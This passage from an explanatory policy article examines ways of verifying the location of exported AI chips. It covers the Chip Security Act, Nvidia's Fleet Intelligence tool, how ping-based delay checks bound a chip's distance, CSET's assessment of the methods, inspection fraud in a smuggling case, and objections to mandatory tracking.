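BIS also lacks a record of where each chip should be, so an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without knowing how many should be there. Licence applications and export filings list what a buyer has received over time, but not what is in a given building now. Avellar and Grunewald note that data-centre operators with Data Center Validated End User status, a special authorisation, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but that BIS's general record-keeping rules don't cover such logs.

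### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS, the Senate version would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, which might be export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server, or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

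The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the listed options include a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the choices as inspections, company attestations (apparently a company's own statements rather than cryptographic attestations) and ping-based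 signals.

The quoted provisions neither require nor exclude satellite positioning. A position that the holder reports without proof would be hard to accept as "reliable verification", but the bill requires reliability only "to the maximum extent practicable". The department therefore has a lot of discretion and could accept audits alone, without any technical check.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. This is a fair reading of the text, although the department could still require surprise visits in its rules. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports the bill and sees its flexibility as an advantage, because data centres without an internet connection could rely on audits.

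The bill is now likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that an amendment by the managers of the Senate's defence bill would include it and two other bills on chip exports. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

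Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Congress had not released the final text as of 4 December, so the March wording could still change. Faisal describes the Act's requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators have kept the choice between technical checks and audits.

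If the president signs the bill in December 2026 with the March deadline intact, the department will have until December 2027 to issue the requirement.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neocloud" providers, companies whose main business is renting out AI processors, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The law does not yet require Nvidia to do this. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It introduced the tool in 2025 as optional software and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the type of processor on which most AI models run. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

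Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, list of chip models or total number of chips in use, and did not say what would happen to a provider that refused. Without the total, readers can't tell what share of Nvidia's chips the tool covers. The 100,000 chips it covers are less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years.

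The tool may also not work on the chips that most need checking. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the necessary attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors. Vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s, an earlier generation. The limit seems to come from Nvidia's product rather than the hardware, since Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location check has already worked on H100s.

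A provider that bought its servers through a distributor and a reseller may have no contract with Nvidia. Chips often change hands several times before reaching the user, as Feldgoise explains, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. A requirement on neoclouds helps honest providers show that they are honest, but it exposes a diverted chip only if someone notices that the chip isn't reporting when it should be.

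#### Is a mandate feasible?

Nvidia's announcement weakens one argument against the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. According to Newsroom America's summary, Foster recalled them reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

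Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company promised to impose a location tool on its own customers, which it would be unlikely to do if the tool could not work. AI Frontiers quotes a former Intel firmware engineer, Petrie, who thinks the update would not be much work for Nvidia.

The association could still be right about a stricter standard. A willing customer can confirm a chip's location, and Nvidia already sells a way to do so. Getting reliable answers from an unwilling customer is harder, and no published test seems to have tried it at scale. The bill would also apply to other chip companies and to older chips.

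Nvidia's position on the smuggling itself has also changed. In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

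### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

The technical method that most proposals favour is delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification. It uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, and works in four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The chip sends the signature back, and the server stops its clock.
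4. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied, and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The signal has to cover the distance *d* twice, so if it travels at speed *v* and the exchange takes time *t*,

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply with a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres of the server. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 kilometres.

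Only the larger figure is a physical limit, because nothing can carry information faster than light in a vacuum. The chip also can't prepare its answer early, because the answer depends on a random number that it learns only when the message arrives. The 1,000-kilometre figure assumes that the signal goes through fibre all the way. Radio signals travel through air faster than that, at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so a verifier who wants proof has to use the larger circle.

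Singapore, for example, is about 3,800 kilometres from Shanghai, so a signal needs at least about 25 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is not in Shanghai.

Like satellite positioning, this method turns travel times into distances. With satellites, the chip holder's equipment measures the times and reports the result, whereas here the verifier's server measures the time on its own clock. The holder can delay the reply, but this only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be.

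#### Why the answer is coarse

Much of the measured time comes from cables that follow roads and coastlines, delays in routers, and the time the chip needs to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the radius of the circle. Satellite signals travel in an almost straight line through nearly empty space, so their remaining errors amount to metres.

The verifier could subtract the chip's signing time, but it would have to be certain that the chip could not sign any faster. Otherwise, the circle would be too small and could exclude the chip's true position.

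The verifier can improve the estimate by repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply, because congestion only adds time. If ten replies take between 10 and 23 milliseconds, it uses the 10. Measuring from several servers also helps, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each one. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

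Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that CSET puts the accuracy of locating a chip by its response time to a server at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal covers that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so reaching this accuracy would require a server very close to the chip and on a direct connection.

The city of Kaliningrad is about 125 kilometres from Gdańsk in a straight line, so a server in Gdańsk could rule out that a chip is in Kaliningrad only if the chip's reply came back within about 0.8 milliseconds. A chip in Gdańsk can reply that quickly over a good connection. If the reply took 2 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 300 kilometres of the server, an area that includes both cities.

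This check is precise enough for most of the world. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, as wanting exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. Singapore and Shanghai are easy to tell apart, but checking a site near a restricted border requires a nearby server. The low precision also benefits honest owners because, according to Transformer, the check does not reveal a chip's exact location and need not expose the data it processes.

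### CSET's four criteria

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, assesses location methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise and two colleagues considered physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and three ways of locating a chip remotely: satellite positioning, analysis of the networks it connects to, and ping-based checks.

Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. The last row of this table gives CSET's verdicts, and the entries above it follow from how each method works:

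| | Satellite positioning | Ping-based check | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | the holder's equipment supplies the evidence | the verifier's server times a signed reply | an inspector sees the chips |
| Accuracy | metres, but for the antenna | tens of kilometres at best | the exact rack |
| Security | depends on equipment that the holder controls | depends on the chip's key and the servers | depends on the inspector noticing substitutes |
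| Repeatability | daily, if the antenna has a usable signal | daily, if the chip is online | occasional, because each visit takes staff and travel |
| CSET's verdict | fails at least on security | meets all four | meets all four |

Satellite positioning is the most precise remote method, but it fails to verify a chip's location because it locates an antenna that may be unrelated to the chip. A ping-based check is far less precise but requires the chip itself to take part.

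The cost estimates favour pings. Avellar and Grunewald repeat IAPS's figures of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The upper figure is less than 3% of the 2027 budget request for BIS. If the network had 500 servers, the running costs would be $5,000 to $25,000 a year for each.

These sums cover the firmware and servers. Someone would also have to keep the records and follow up on the alerts, so CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

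CSET's researchers compared pings with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The result therefore holds across everything the researchers varied, but the simulations cannot establish unknown facts, such as how many smugglers would learn to defeat the check. Feldgoise says that the amount of smuggling a check would deter is "unknowable".

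CSET recommends that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the criteria, then decide after a test period whether to prescribe one. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and for reporting any chip that turns up elsewhere. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, because a chip company that ran them would be checking its own customers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's location technology measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs.

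### Inspections and returned chips

Inspectors can be deceived too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

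Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the identities of the people they meet, examine labels for tampering and test that the machines work. Cryptographic attestation from a chip that is switched on would be better evidence than a label. An inspector who asks for it combines the strengths of both methods that CSET approved, because the chip proves its identity while the inspector is next to it.

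Video is cheaper. Fixed cameras can watch a hall continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material, or an employee can walk through the building with a camera while a remote auditor gives unexpected instructions. But software can now generate convincing false video in real time. Mainly for this reason, Avellar and Grunewald suggest encrypted feeds, cameras that film one another and random requests. They rate video as moderately effective, while CSET thinks it is not secure enough.

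The two studies disagree more sharply about having owners send in chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. They rate the method as highly effective. The closest method in CSET's study, inspection by mail, fails that study's security test.

How much random returns reveal depends on how many chips are missing. If an owner has diverted a share *q* of the chips and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance that it asks for at least one missing chip is approximately

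$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose a site bought 2,000 chips and has diverted 5% of them. If BIS asked for 60 chips, it would have a 95% chance of picking a missing one. If it asked for 2, the chance would be about 10%. But if the buyer was a shell company that passed on all its chips, asking for one chip would be enough.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that random returns would be a small burden. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, or nine in every 2,000. They say random returns would add only a small fraction to this, which could describe two extra returns a year but not sixty. Returns on that scale would catch companies that exist only on paper, but would usually miss a real data centre that had sold a few racks.

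Inspections of any kind also cover only the sites someone has chosen to inspect. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early safeguards relied heavily on checking particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme before 1991. Afterwards, the agency began to consider everything it knew about a country. They want chip checks to combine several methods too, and would reserve visits for the riskiest sites.

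### Where ping-based checks fall short

The speed of light limits where a reply could have come from. To conclude that the chip is there, the verifier has to assume that only this chip could have produced the reply. As Scher and Thiergart warned, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer for it. IAPS's near-term proposal relies on firmware and software, which can be quick to deploy, but the key is only as safe as the hardware that stores it. Fingerprinting a GPU by its internal delays would avoid the need to store a secret, though the method is newer.

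The landmark servers also have to be trustworthy, because measurements from one controlled by an attacker would be worthless. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a holder with an unusually fast connection could make a chip seem closer than it is. This works only if the verifier calculates distance from ordinary internet speeds. Using the speed of light in a vacuum prevents it, but the verifier then has to accept larger circles and put servers closer to the chips. The proposed remedies are a dense network of servers around high-risk countries and a central register that ties each chip to a site.

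A chip can respond to landmark servers only when it is installed, switched on and connected, so the servers cannot locate it between the factory and the data centre. Smugglers often divert chips during that period, and the trackers that US agents hide in shipments are so far the only electronic check known to cover it. Some legitimate data centres also keep their machines off the internet, and these would need inspections.

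A chip that has not moved can fail the test because of network problems. If a data centre's connection breaks and its traffic detours through another continent, replies might take 120 milliseconds. The circle would then have a radius of 18,000 kilometres, nearly half the Earth's circumference, and contain almost every country. The reply would still be genuine, but the measurement would be useless. A regulator should record such a result as "unknown". Treating it as evidence of diversion would be the same mistake as locking chips in the Gulf because of a neighbour's jamming.

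Such failures should still be easier to fix than satellite failures. The verifier can try again an hour later or use another server, and a company can ask its network provider for a better route. An owner whose antenna is being jammed by a foreign army has neither option. But nobody has published a false alarm rate for a large fleet of chips, so this comparison is based on how the methods work, not on measurements.

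### Is tracking worth its cost?

Some critics doubt that any location check is worthwhile. Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would require vast infrastructure, international cooperation and intensive checking. The estimates of a few hundred servers and a few million dollars a year address the objection about infrastructure, but not the one about cooperation. BIS cannot visit a suspect site abroad without some consent from the local government, so it may be unable to follow up on an alert.

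The same article's point that location means little without context applies above all to rented chips. A Chinese company can rent processors in Malaysia over the internet without moving any hardware, and all of them would pass a location check. Other measures deal with rental. The Commerce Department has new rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide, and another of the chip bills in the defence package targets Chinese firms that use advanced chips in foreign data centres. Location checks would then cover smuggled hardware, which remains a large problem if the 450,000 estimate is even roughly right.

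The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that mandatory location features would create security holes in the chips and in the systems that depend on them. Any new code that answers outside messages gives attackers another target, but how serious this is depends on what the code can do. Avellar and Grunewald describe a limited interface that receives a number and returns a signature, and does not need to read a customer's data or stop the chip. Data centres already accept greater risks from the software they use to manage their machines.

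China has raised the same worry. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The agency pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features and said they should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

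The bill's supporters reply that they want the same thing. The CAIS Action Fund maintains that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". On that wording, the Act would not require Nvidia to build a kill switch, but it also would not stop the company from building one or a later law from requiring one.

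China's objection matters less commercially than it did in 2025. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200 chips there, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the last quarter. The bill also mainly targets chips that are supposed to be outside China.

Buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia matter more, since their chips would have to respond to the location checks. Some of them may also suspect that a channel built for location could later be used for other purposes. CSET's plan to have a third party run the servers would protect these buyers from Nvidia's commercial interests, but it might not reassure anyone who distrusts the US government, because BIS would certify the operator.
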